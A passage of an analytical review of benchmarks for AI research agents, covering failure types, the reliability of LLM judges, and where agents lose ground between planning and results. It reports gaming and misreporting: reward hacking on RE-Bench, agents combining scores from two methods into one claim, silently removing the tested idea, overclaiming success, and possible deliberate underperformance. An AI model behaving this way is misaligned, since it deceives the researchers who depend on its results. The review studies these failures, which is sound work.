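These percentages add up to 135%, so they can't all be shares of the same total. In the full list of failure types, the execution percentages add up to 100%, and the design and conclusion percentages each add up to about 100%. Each figure is therefore a share of the failures in its own phase. The implementation list is much longer, but it presumably works the same way.

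The 39.71% is therefore the share of implementation failures that involved missing components, not of all failures or all runs. The percentages also don't show whether missing components were more common than configuration errors. If there were twice as many execution failures as implementation failures, configuration errors would be more common.

The table gives the largest categories in the full list.

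| Phase | Type of failure | Share of that phase's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Required variables left out | 19.84% |
| Design | Variables incomplete or misclassified | 16.05% |
| Design | All variables left out | 13.10% |
| Implementation | Essential components missing | 39.71% |
| Implementation | Evaluation metric incomplete | 2.15% |
| Execution | Environment or packages misconfigured | 29.38% |
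| Execution | Script or file errors | 23.84% |
| Execution | Missing package | 11.90% |
| Conclusion | Content missing | 26.18% |
| Conclusion | Results interpreted wrongly | 19.66% |
| Conclusion | Outcome stated incompletely | 14.43% |

Some categories are so similar that merging them would change the ranking. The three design categories above all concern missing or misclassified variables and together make up about half of the design failures. Misconfigured environments and missing packages together account for 41% of the execution failures. "Missing Setup Script File" also appears twice in the execution list.

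"Missing essential components" covers different kinds of omissions. One agent left out the step that used GPT-3.5 to filter questions, and others left out techniques such as Mixup, which blends training images to make a model more robust. Some of these omissions would crash the program, but many would let it run and produce results for the wrong experiment.

### Errors that stop the program

A crash at least gives the agent an error message to work from. On EXP-Bench, for example, one script crashed because the installed library didn't recognize the model name moganet_tiny. Other runs stopped because a checkpoint file was missing.

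Early agents often got stuck while debugging. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested agents that used GPT-4 or Claude 1 and could take at most 30 or 50 actions. Keeping a research log made these agents more likely to attempt big changes and then get stuck debugging them. On the easiest tasks, agents without a log did better.

By 2026, stronger agents could usually get past such errors. The main ResearchGym agent, which used GPT-5, worked on five problems from papers published in 2025. For each problem, it received the data, the evaluation code and existing methods, but not the paper's method, and had to find a better method. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and $10 in model fees.

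About 15% of the agent's actions returned an error, but it still got a valid score on the main part of the task in 12 of 15 runs. Only one of those scores beat the best existing method. On average, the agent completed only 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks.

In its one success, the agent found a better way to explain predictions about time series. Its method scored 0.589 on the main measure, compared with 0.463 for the paper's method. Garikaparthi and colleagues note that in this run the agent tracked its results and made targeted changes. In many other runs it changed several things at once, so it was unclear which change had helped.

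### Warning signs that agents misread

Some failures leave evidence that the agent could check but don't produce a clear error message. In one ResearchGym run, a training job that Claude Code had started crashed, and its log stopped updating at 12:57 p.m. Claude Code looked at the log at least six times that evening and noticed that the timestamp was stuck, but decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer.

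Agents also made the opposite mistake. One that could run several jobs at once saw empty logs, assumed that all three of its jobs had failed, and canceled them after 52 minutes. It scored zero. Neither agent had a reliable way to tell a slow job from a failed one. Garikaparthi and colleagues suggest comparing each new version of a log with the previous one.

In another run, the GPT-5 agent received a short description of the original paper's idea, which was to train a reinforcement-learning system partly on artificially generated experience. The agent's plan followed the idea closely, but the log recorded zero examples from its generator at every checkpoint. The agent nevertheless predicted that its scores would improve substantially. Its final score was 71, compared with 4,101 for the paper's method.

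*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes similar overconfidence in four attempts to turn an idea into a machine-learning paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the experiments, while Claude Code ran them and wrote the papers. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on detecting efforts to bypass a model's safety rules, and a conference for papers with AI first authors accepted it.

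In one attempt, the system tested its hypothesis even though its baseline, the standard method used for comparison, performed 95% below published results. A new method could easily beat that baseline without being any good. Trehan and Chopra trace some of the overconfidence to the agent that evaluated the experiments, which relied on summary reports instead of the raw logs. Even in the attempt that led to the accepted paper, no agent flagged obviously faulty output until a person stepped in.

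Huang and colleagues' agents were already making this kind of error in 2023. They sometimes made up their progress, so their instructions required them to state whether each result had been confirmed. A year later, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) still listed hallucination and long-term planning among the main challenges.

### Mistakes that don't show in the output

The hardest mistakes to notice are those that leave the program running and the results looking normal. FIRE-Bench is designed to expose them. Its main set has 30 tasks, each based on a published finding about how language models behave. The agent receives a research question, the data and the metric, and must design the experiment itself. Wang and colleagues then compare its conclusions with the paper's findings:

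F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

where P is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports, and R is the share of the paper's findings that the agent recovered. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100. The agents installed what they needed without much trouble, and most of their errors came from planning and from drawing conclusions.

In one task, agents had to test whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of certain races. The original researchers removed every mention of race from the patients' notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. According to Wang and colleagues, all four agents added labels to notes that still contained clues about race. Their programs ran, but the comparison was faulty, and two of the agents scored zero.

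However, elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues print a report in which an agent describes removing those clues first. That agent found no significant differences between races, though it could use only 182 of the model's 500 answers. If the report is accurate, at least one agent did include the missing control, so its different result does not prove that it planned badly. The agent may not have removed every clue, but the case shows how hard it is to diagnose a planning error from a wrong answer.

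Agents also missed patterns in their own data. In one study, a language model used information best when it came at the beginning or end of a long text. An agent repeated the experiment and reported that accuracy fell at later positions, but missed the slight recovery at the end.

FIRE-Bench could mislabel good research as failure, because an agent might reach a valid conclusion that the paper doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases and classed only 4.5% to 10.9% of unsupported claims, depending on the agent, as plausible alternatives. Most of the unsupported claims contradicted the paper or didn't address the question.

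#### When a repair removes the experiment

Trehan and Chopra describe how a visible error can turn into a hidden one. One of their ideas combined a world model (a learned simulation of an environment) with a new way of searching for good actions. Training reached its time limits after 1% of the planned steps. Claude Code responded by rewriting the program with a simpler standard method, which removed the idea the experiment was supposed to test. A reader who saw only the working program would not know that the idea was gone.

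Outdated information from training data causes similar problems. Claude Code kept using an outdated command for making files available on a cloud service, despite having current documentation. It also installed an old version of a library, although its instructions required it to search for the latest one. When something failed, it often attributed the failure to the libraries and went back to the versions it knew from training. Outdated default settings may be harder to notice than outdated commands, because they can change a result without causing a crash or a warning.

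Other errors appear only when someone checks how the agent combined its results. In a ResearchGym task on matching images with text, Claude Code tested two versions of its method. One found the right text for 79.0% of images but almost never found the right image for a text, while the other did the reverse. The agent reported the better score from each version as if one method had achieved both. Garikaparthi and colleagues rejected the result.

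Outsiders often can't make such checks. Of the 24 AI-scientist systems Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

### Are hidden mistakes becoming more common?

Hidden mistakes probably make up a larger share of failures than they did in 2023, at least on tasks with simple software. In 2025, most of the EXP-Bench runs that Kon and colleagues checked failed to execute properly. By 2026, setup problems caused only about 5% of attempts on the corrected version of CORE-Bench to fail. Agents on FIRE-Bench and ResearchGym also usually got their code running but failed for other reasons.

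The share of failures caused by hidden mistakes can rise even if agents are no more careless, because fewer runs crash before they can produce a wrong result. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs crash, and half of the other 40 give a wrong result. Hidden mistakes then cause 20 of the 80 failures, or 25%. If only 10 runs crash and half of the rest are still wrong, hidden mistakes cause 45 of the 55 failures, or 82%. The agent now succeeds 45 times instead of 20, but it also produces more than twice as many wrong results that look finished.

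In FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues replaced o4-mini with GPT-5 on the same tasks with the same scaffold, and the average score rose from 31.9 to 37.9. Among unsupported claims, the share unrelated to the question fell from 47.7% to 28.3%, while the share that contradicted the paper rose from 42.0% to 66.7%. GPT-5's unsupported claims were more often wrong answers to the right question. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the percentages don't show whether the number of contradictory claims rose.

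The type of task can matter as much as the model. On five extra FIRE-Bench tasks about training neural networks, which needed more computing, the GPT-5 agent exceeded its 60-minute limit three times, and implementation and execution again became the main problems. The apparent trend may partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to test. Trehan and Chopra's four attempts don't resolve this because, as they note, their method can't measure how common each failure is.

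### When an agent doesn't try its best

A log can also contain failures that have little to do with ability, such as refusals. Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks on *PAPERBENCHX*. An open refusal is easy to recognize. When the EXP-Bench judge finds invented data in a log, it checks for possible reasons, including ethical refusals.

An agent that does less than it could without saying so is harder to recognize. Wang and colleagues use "laziness" for runs that test only a few samples, and "premature termination" for runs that end once the agent has written its scripts or plan. Both labels describe the agent's behavior but don't explain it. An agent might test too few samples because it misjudged how many it needed.

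When an agent stops early on PaperBench, the log may not show whether it misunderstood its instructions or chose to do less. FIRE-Bench has a label for actions that a safety filter blocks, but that label would not apply to an agent that deliberately does less without saying so.

These labels therefore can't show how much agents deliberately holding back lowers their scores. A better test would be to give an agent the same coding task under two descriptions, only one of which it might object to, and compare the results.

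## Do partial credit and automated judges inflate subtask scores?

Grading errors can create part of the gap between an agent's subtask and end-to-end scores. Judges sometimes pass code that doesn't implement the method, which inflates the subtask score, and strict tests sometimes reject correct results, which lowers the end-to-end score. On PaperBench, these errors could explain some of the drop from code scores to result scores, but probably less than half.

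### How reliable is PaperBench's judge?

Starace and colleagues built a separate test, JudgeEval, to measure how often an LLM judge agrees with people. It uses partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some replications started from scratch and others from the paper's original code. People marked each leaf criterion as a pass or a fail, and the judge then marked the same criteria.

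The agreement score is F1, which FIRE-Bench also uses. Here it combines precision (the share of items the judge passed that people also passed) with recall (the share of items people passed that the judge also passed). A perfect judge scores 1. The o3-mini judge graded the agents in PaperBench's main experiments.

| Type of criterion | Random marking | o3-mini judge | o1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
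| Code Development | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Execution | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Result Match | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The o3-mini judge is close to perfect at grading results, but only about halfway between random marking and perfect agreement at grading code. It can check a result by comparing two numbers, but it grades code only by reading it. It may also overlook correct code, because in a large repository it reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant.

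PaperBench's highest scores, the ones for code, therefore come from its least reliable grading. The o1 judge cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini, but its own score for grading code was only 0.02 higher.

### Why F1 doesn't show the direction of the errors

F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × correct passes ÷ (2 × correct passes + wrong passes + wrong fails)

Wrong passes raise an agent's score and wrong fails lower it, but they affect F1 in the same way. Suppose that an agent's code truly meets 50 of 100 criteria. These three made-up judges would all have an F1 of 0.72:

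| Judge | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Score the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 36 | 14 | 14 | 50% |
| Lenient | 45 | 30 | 5 | 75% |
| Strict | 30 | 3 | 20 | 33% |

So the 0.72 for code does not show whether PaperBench's code scores are too high or too low. PaperBench also reports an overall precision and recall, both 0.83. Equal precision and recall would mean that wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. But these figures are averages over papers and combine all three types of criterion, so the judge could still be lenient on code and strict on another type.

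### How a judge's errors change a score

To find the direction, we need two error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of met criteria that the judge passes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmet criteria that it passes by mistake. If an agent truly meets a share p of the criteria, then

observed pass rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose an agent meets 20 of 100 criteria, and a judge correctly passes 80% of met criteria but also wrongly passes 20% of unmet ones. The judge passes 16 of the 20 met criteria and 16 of the 80 unmet ones. The agent scores 32% instead of 20%, and half of its passes are wrong.

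The same judge would give a strong agent too little credit. If the agent meets 80 of the 100 criteria, the judge passes 64 of those and four of the other 20, for a score of 68%. Wrong passes and wrong fails balance when

p = FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR)

which is 50% for this judge. It inflates scores below 50% and deflates scores above it, so it also makes agents look more alike. The real difference between these two agents is 60 points, but their scores differ by only 36.

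A stricter judge can deflate a weak agent's score too. If the judge has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%, an agent with a true score of 20% would get 13.6%.

Using a single pair of error rates is a simplification, because an automated judge can reject an empty repository more easily than code that looks right but does the wrong thing. The false-positive rate probably rises as agents get better at writing plausible code.

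### What people find when they review the work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review of the same code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects and passed tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions in full and found none that a project could accept without further work.

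Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. One of them had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a whole task.

Most of the drop from 38% to zero came from the stricter standard, not from tests that passed broken code. Most of the missing items, such as documentation, would not invalidate an experiment. The share of passes that were wrong, one in four, is more relevant to research, but it comes from a tiny sample.

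In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models. The patches addressed tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved 68% of them. To correct for this inconsistency among reviewers, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. On average, approval rates were 35 percentage points below the automatic test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it.

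Maintainers judged the human patches to be, on average, about 90% of the way to acceptable, but approved only 68% of them. The average partial-credit score was therefore about 22 points above the pass rate, even though real projects had already accepted these patches. A gap of that size between an agent's average score and its rate of full success is not, on its own, evidence of serious mistakes.

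### Code that only resembles the method

Software tests run the code, whereas *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has a judge closely read code that agents write from a paper. The benchmark uses 30 machine-learning papers from 2025 and lists 1,491 specific claims about how their methods work, such as a learning rate, a formula or the order of the training steps. Four models in three scaffolds wrote code for every paper.

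A GPT-5.5 judge scored each claim from 0 (missing or contradicted) to 1 (faithfully implemented) in steps of 0.25. The average score was 0.221, and the best combination of model and scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a scaffold built to turn papers into code, reached 0.301. Agents did best on numerical settings (0.290) and worst on experimental protocols (0.160), which cover datasets, baselines and metrics.

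In 40.8% of the zero scores, the repository contained code with recognizable names that didn't do what the paper described. Another 16.2% were stubs, or placeholders that the agent had never filled in. A less careful judge could have passed much of this code and inflated the score, because finding a function called "frequency_filter" is much easier than checking that it filters the right frequencies.

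However, the *SA-Bench* scores may be too low. The judge was instructed to prefer lower scores unless the mechanism is visible in the code. Simple rules also gave 30% to 40% of claims a zero before they reached the judge, for example when the claim's keywords didn't appear in the repository, so correct code with unexpected names could get a zero. These rules must have produced most of the zeros, which made up only 39% of all scores. Hu and colleagues checked 200 scores by hand and agreed with about 87%, but they don't report whether the other 13% were mostly too high or too low.

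### Consistent judges can still be wrong

The Replica benchmark, by Falck and colleagues, gives its judge more information. An agent has an hour to replicate one figure from a paper. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claim rather than on details such as axis ranges. A GPT-5.5 judge then has ten minutes to inspect the agent's files and log, and can rerun the code.

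Falck and colleagues asked researchers who had or were pursuing PhDs to rank the same attempts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, (1 + tau) ÷ 2 is the share of pairs of attempts that both rankings put in the same order.

| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
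| Rubric judge and a human | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge with no rubric, and a human | 0.15 | about 58% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |

The judge agrees with itself far more than it agrees with people. This consistency makes it useful for training, which needs a steady signal, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks, because the study used the tasks on which the two judges disagreed most. Humans also agreed little with each other, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

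In a second test, experts reviewed 41 cases in which the judge strongly preferred Faraday, an agent trained on the judge's scores, to both Claude and Codex. The experts agreed in 29 (71%), well above the one-third expected by chance. But the test covered only the judge's clearest preferences. In the other 12 cases, the experts did not share its strong preference, and training may have taught Faraday habits that this judge rewards more than people would.

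A judge could add 20 points to every attempt without changing the ranking, so rankings can't show whether scores are inflated. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two LLM judges marked the same 81,469 checks on long research reports. They agreed on 85.4% of the checks and ranked the agents almost identically, but one passed 56% of the checks and the other 48%. The stricter judge's overall scores were eight points lower on average. The same work could therefore get a subtask score of 56% from one judge and 48% from the other. Two judges also disagreed on ResearchFlow-Eval.

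Scores also depend on the rubric. In an experiment in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the same model wrote three rubrics for each coding task from the same instructions. Scores for the same code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020). Averaging repeated gradings with one rubric would miss most of this uncertainty.

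*Into the Unknown* (2026) gives an example of a consistent judge that was too generous. Its two judges repeated their own ratings 89.7% and 94.9% of the time. One judge concluded with high confidence that the method in an AI-written paper was based on earlier research, because the paper compared it with several older methods. A human expert agreed that the paper made these comparisons but objected that they didn't explain why the new method took the form it did. The judge had given credit for the presence of an argument even though the argument was weak.

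### When agents game the score

Programs that calculate a score avoid these disagreements, but an agent may find a way to raise its score without doing the work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several models that exploited bugs in scoring code or obtained the answer used to check their work. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, including every run of one RE-Bench task.

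One possible reason is that agents on RE-Bench can see the whole scoring function. METR mentions others too, including the difficulty of the tasks.

Gaming a metric raises the final score, so it would make the gap look smaller. METR removes the cases it finds from its published results, but some may remain. In one set of RE-Bench runs, it searched for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the logs. Together, the two methods found five cases, only two of which turned up in both searches.

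An LLM judge has no scoring function to tamper with, but an agent can still mislead it with code or reports. Replica and PaperBench both hide their rubrics from agents, which makes it harder for agents to tailor their work to the judge, but Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes in PaperBench.

### When the grading is too harsh

An agent may lose points for a valid approach that the rubric doesn't include, as on EXP-Bench. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the papers in PaperBench would have been equally valid.

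The missing details that Xiang and colleagues found in papers lower scores for people and agents alike. PaperBench reduces the problem by giving agents a list of clarifications from the papers' authors. For some papers, the judge also gets reference information that the agent doesn't see. This should make grading more accurate, but it doesn't help the agent fill in what the paper omitted.

Automatic tests have similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software tasks, and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected correct code. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete code. Software engineers identified insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and an automated review did so in 4.1%.

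The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of all the tasks were broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may have been for correct code, but they show that a broken task doesn't always lower the score.

Harsh grading lowers end-to-end scores more than it lowers partial credit. Suppose an agent meets all 16 items on a checklist, about the average length on ARE-bench, and the judge correctly passes each item 98% of the time. The agent's partial credit would average 98%, but if the judge's errors were independent, the agent would be recorded as a full success only 72% of the time (0.98^16). At 95% accuracy per item, that falls to 44%. Wrong passes can turn a near miss into a success, but only if the judge wrongly passes every item the agent missed.

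A judge that is slightly too strict on every item can still widen the gap between subtask and end-to-end scores. CORE-Bench's faulty grading had this effect, because one wrongly rejected answer made an agent fail the whole task.

### How much of PaperBench's gap could come from the judge?

The evidence suggests that judges inflate scores when they read code without running it, at least when the agent is weak. *SA-Bench* found a lot of code with the right names and the wrong behavior, and a weak agent leaves many criteria unmet that a judge could pass by mistake. This evidence is indirect because nobody has published the judge's false-positive rate on the code that PaperBench's agents wrote.

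The published scores still limit how often the judge could have wrongly passed a result. An observed pass rate is a weighted average of the judge's false-positive and true-positive rates, so it lies between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.7% on results with BasicAgent, which means the judge wrongly passed at most about 0.7% of the results the agent failed to match. Even if the judge caught only half of the real matches, the true score would be about 1.4%, so it can't have missed many successful replications.

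Claude's 35.4% on code leaves much more room for error. With the made-up judge from earlier (a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%), its true score would be

(35.4 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 25.7%

and the gap between code and results would shrink from 34.7 points to about 25.

The judge's F1 of 0.72 on JudgeEval suggests a limit on how much it inflated Claude's score. Its precision there must have been at least 0.56, the value if it never failed correct code (0.72 ÷ (2 − 0.72) = 0.56). At that precision, about 20 of Claude's 35.4 points would be deserved, leaving a gap of about 19 points. This lower limit assumes that the judge was as precise on Claude's code as on the JudgeEval attempts. It may have been less precise, because some of those attempts started from the original authors' code and probably met more of the criteria.

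The same correction would raise the human participants' code score from 72.4% to about 87%, because this judge lowers scores that should be above 50%. Judge errors may therefore exaggerate the agents' drop from code to results and understate the gap between agents and human researchers on code.

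## Which stages account for most of the gap?

In the best evidence from 2026, agents lose the most between getting code to run and getting results that support the claim. Part of that loss starts earlier, when the agent decides which experiments to run. Which stage accounts for the most loss also depends on how much of the work is already done for the agent. Even with perfect grading, it would be hard to identify that stage, because one run can fail several checks at once.

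### Why the order of the checks matters

When graders apply several checks in turn and drop a run at its first failure, the last check can remove only runs that passed all the others, so its effect can look small even if many runs would fail it. On EXP-Bench, Kon and colleagues checked execution last, and that check lowered the average score by just 0.2 percentage points. But only 33.2% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's checked runs executed. Checking execution first would have removed 66.8 points from that agent's score.

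A made-up example with two checks shows the problem. Out of 100 runs, 30 have correct code that runs, 10 have correct code that doesn't run, 20 have incorrect code that runs, and 40 fail both checks. The total loss is always 70 runs, but its division depends on the order:

| Order | Lost to incorrect code | Lost to failure to run |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness first | 60 | 10 |
| Running first | 20 | 50 |
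| Average of both orders | 40 | 30 |

One remedy is to average over both orders, which assigns each check the runs that failed it alone plus half of the 40 that failed both. With more checks, averaging over every possible order divides each failed run equally among the checks it failed. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

We can apply the same calculation to the Claude agent on EXP-Bench if we treat design, implementation and conclusion as a single check. The agent got all three right in 0.7% of runs. It got all three right and the code also executed in 0.4% of the runs checked for execution. Execution lowers the score by 66.8 points if counted first, 0.3 points if counted last, and about 34 points on average, which is a third of the total loss. This is approximate because the 0.7% and the 0.4% come from different sets of runs. Counting design, implementation and conclusion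 separately would reduce execution's share.

Averaging divides a failure among stages but can't identify which stage caused it. If an agent never wrote its training code, the script won't run, and averaging would attribute half of that failure to execution. Correcting one stage and measuring how much the later ones improve is more informative. Jiang and colleagues did this for three agents on ResearchFlow-Eval.

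### Nine systems on one project

Jiang and colleagues released ResearchFlow-Eval in October 2026. Its main task comes from a paper about decoding movement from brain recordings. The electrodes pick up different neurons from one session to the next, so a decoder trained on earlier sessions may fail on a new one. Each system receives the data, a brief that suggests an approach, one graphics processor and up to 72 hours, and must take the project from literature review to finished paper.

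Five of the nine systems were general-purpose coding agents, two were coding agents with added research skills, and two had their own research workflows. Each system ran twice, and two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded both runs. The table averages all four evaluations of the nine systems on a scale from 0 to 100 and splits the execution stage into its four dimensions.

| Part of the project | Stage or dimension | Average score |
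|---|---|---|
| Design and planning (60.9) | Literature review | 70.1 |
| | Research claims | 51.7 |
| | Method design | 70.1 |
| | Experiment planning | 51.6 |
| Execution (42.2) | Module development: is the method's code complete and correct? | 56.8 |
| | Code execution: did the experiments run as they should? | 41.8 |
| | Result quality: does the evidence support each claim? | 26.8 |
| | Claim completion: how far did the system get in testing each claim? | 43.3 |
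| Analysis and writing (45.7) | Analysis of results | 45.9 |
| | Paper writing | 45.6 |

All nine systems scored 6.3 to 37.7 points lower on execution than on design and planning. But they were not good at planning experiments, which is part of design, and scored lower on it than on writing the method's code.

Result quality was the lowest of the four execution scores for every system except Claude Code. The two systems with their own workflows scored zero on it, one because its runs failed because of a missing import and a misidentified dataset. Without those two, the average result quality score rises to 34.4, still the lowest of the four.

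The grading scale accounts for some of this. A complete, valid experiment whose result contradicts the claim earns 3 out of 4 for claim completion but only 1 out of 4 for result quality. A system could test its method properly and still score low on result quality because the method performed worse than the paper's.

In the second runs, Claude Opus 5 gave two systems 100 for result quality even though it judged that each had met only three of its ten claims. Under the rubric, a perfect score should require all ten. GPT-6 Astra gave the same two runs 30. Using 30 for both would lower the average for result quality from 26.8 to about 23, so if the scores of 100 are wrong, they made execution look better than it was.

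#### Which claims held up

The project has ten required claims. Four are about what the method must do, such as giving the same output when the recorded neurons appear in a different order. The other six are about what the experiments must show, such as that the method beats older decoders on all three subjects.

In the first run, the nine systems met 14 of their 90 claims with Claude Opus 5 as the judge and only five with GPT-6 Astra. In the second run, the counts were 16 and nine. Of the 14 claims that Claude Opus 5 accepted in the first run, 13 were about the method. The systems met only one of the 54 claims about experimental results, when the GPT-6 Astra agent showed that its decoder processed recordings faster than real time. The systems could often build a working component, but they almost never showed that the whole method performed as required.

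The agents often reported more success than the grading supported. In the first run, the agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported eight successful claims, but only three and four, respectively, held up under Claude Opus 5's grading. The systems wrote their own claims and never saw the official success criteria, so some of these may have been honest reports of success against easier criteria. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its decoder with 70% of the neurons, while the official test required 20%. But in the main comparison, its decoder lost on the human subject even to one of the baselines it had chosen itself.

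Trying again seldom helped. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its main accuracy measure on one subject from 0.49 to 0.54 over six attempts but still did not meet the criterion. DeepScientist, a system with its own workflow, made 34 attempts across its claims without meeting the criterion for any of them.

#### Starting from correct inputs

Jiang and colleagues also tested three agents in stagewise runs, in which the execution stage began with a literature review, claims, method and experiment plan derived from the paper. The table compares these with ordinary runs, in which agents built on their own earlier work. The last two columns show the total number of claims met across all four evaluations, out of 40.

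| Agent | Execution score, own inputs | Execution score, paper's inputs | Gain | Claims met, own inputs | Claims met, paper's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40.5 | 60.0 | 19.5 | 4 | 16 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 83.9 | 31.4 | 6 | 29 |
| Kimi Code, K3 | 57.9 | 76.8 | 18.9 | 13 | 25 |

Part of the execution deficit therefore comes from earlier stages. When given the paper's inputs, Claude Code and Kimi Code scored higher on execution than on design and planning, where each agent's published stage scores average about 73. Only Codex still scored lower on execution (60, against 77 for design and planning).

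The gains may overstate how much a good plan helps, because the paper's inputs also listed the ten required claims and their success criteria. An agent that knows it must test the decoder with 20% of the neurons will run that test even without a good plan. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving agents the criteria and letting them write their own plans.

ResearchFlow-Eval also has only two source papers. The second is about forecasting time series with a very small model, and Jiang and colleagues ran eight systems on it once each, with one judge. Execution again scored lower than design (41.8 against 66.9), and the systems met 25 of 88 claims. But Codex met all 11 claims with GPT-5.6 Sol and none with GPT-6 Astra, which was the stronger model on the first paper. Results that vary this much can't show how common the execution deficit is across machine learning.

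### The evidence for each explanation

#### Incomplete implementation

An agent may fail to write everything the experiment needs. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, had eight agents attempt 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields. An LLM judge with access to the code, logs and data labeled the failures in all 800 runs. In 72.1% of the runs, the code did not match the method the agent claimed to have used.

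*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) also identifies incomplete procedures and departures from the required method as the most common failures, ahead of running out of resources and failing to execute.

This explanation overlaps with the next two, because missing code can crash a program or produce a wrong number.

#### Failure to run

The scores on PaperBench and EXP-Bench suggest that most code written by the agents of 2025 did not run successfully. A newer paper, *PaperDoctor* (2026), describes a system that checks a paper's claims by rerunning its experiments. Only 18% of the system's plans were ready to run at first. After an agent had removed what obstacles it could, 53% ran.

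Fei and colleagues' results may not contradict this, even though engineering faults made up only 7.9% of their failure labels. The judge assigned 12,712 labels to 800 runs, so 7.9% is about 1,000 labels, or more than one per run on average. Engineering faults could therefore have affected a large share of the runs while making up a small share of the labels, many of which were for weak reasoning and overclaiming. Fei and colleagues also warn that benchmarks with ready-made environments make execution look solved because they remove the place where these faults concentrate.

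#### Wrong results from running code

This explanation has the strongest direct evidence. The system in *PaperDoctor* ran 132 of 167 planned checks on prominent ICML papers, but only 19 of the 132 reproduced the published number. Some mismatches may be due to problems in the papers rather than the agent.

On *PAPERBENCHX*, the ten agents averaged 62.7% for modeling and 61.8% for execution but only 42.9% for validation, where graders check whether the output supports the paper's claim. In one task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation. Most of the benchmark's tasks come from outside machine learning. Qiu and colleagues found the same drop in the physics agents they tested.

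A repair task on ARE-bench shows how code that runs can hide a change of method. Two agents had to restart the training of a model that matches photographs with three-dimensional scans. Both succeeded, but only one passed all 20 checklist items. The other passed 16 because it had changed the model's loss functions, labels and coordinates. Lin and colleagues found at least one correctness error in 86% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the model.

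Agents sometimes notice that a result is wrong and report it anyway. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the judge found that the agent had identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work but left its conclusion unchanged. They consider such labels less certain than labels based on a visible mismatch between files.

#### Poor design

Wang and colleagues found on FIRE-Bench that agents tend to make more of their mistakes in planning and conclusions when they must design the experiment themselves. Fei and colleagues' judge found that 52.5% of runs included an experiment that did not test the agent's stated hypothesis.

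ARE-bench also seems to support this explanation, since design had the second-lowest pass rate when averaged over seven models. But a task passes a stage only if every checklist item for that stage passes, and some stages have more items than others. So the last column estimates the pass rate for a single item, assuming that errors are independent and every task has the average number of items.

| Stage | Tasks that passed | Items per task | Implied pass rate per item |
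|---|---|---|---|
| Data and environment | 86.4% | 2.3 | 94% |
| Literature survey | 77.7% | 4.3 | 94% |
| Code | 71.3% | 6.8 | 95% |
| Analysis | 71.2% | 2.7 | 88% |
| Writing | 61.9% | 8.6 | 95% |
| Design | 59.5% | 6.5 | 92% |
| Execution | 57.4% | 5.2 | 90% |

On this estimate, analysis becomes the hardest stage, followed by execution, while design moves closer to the middle. Setting up data and software no longer looks much easier than the rest. The differences are small and the assumptions are rough, but the calculation shows that a stage can score low because its checklist is long.

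#### Short time or compute budgets

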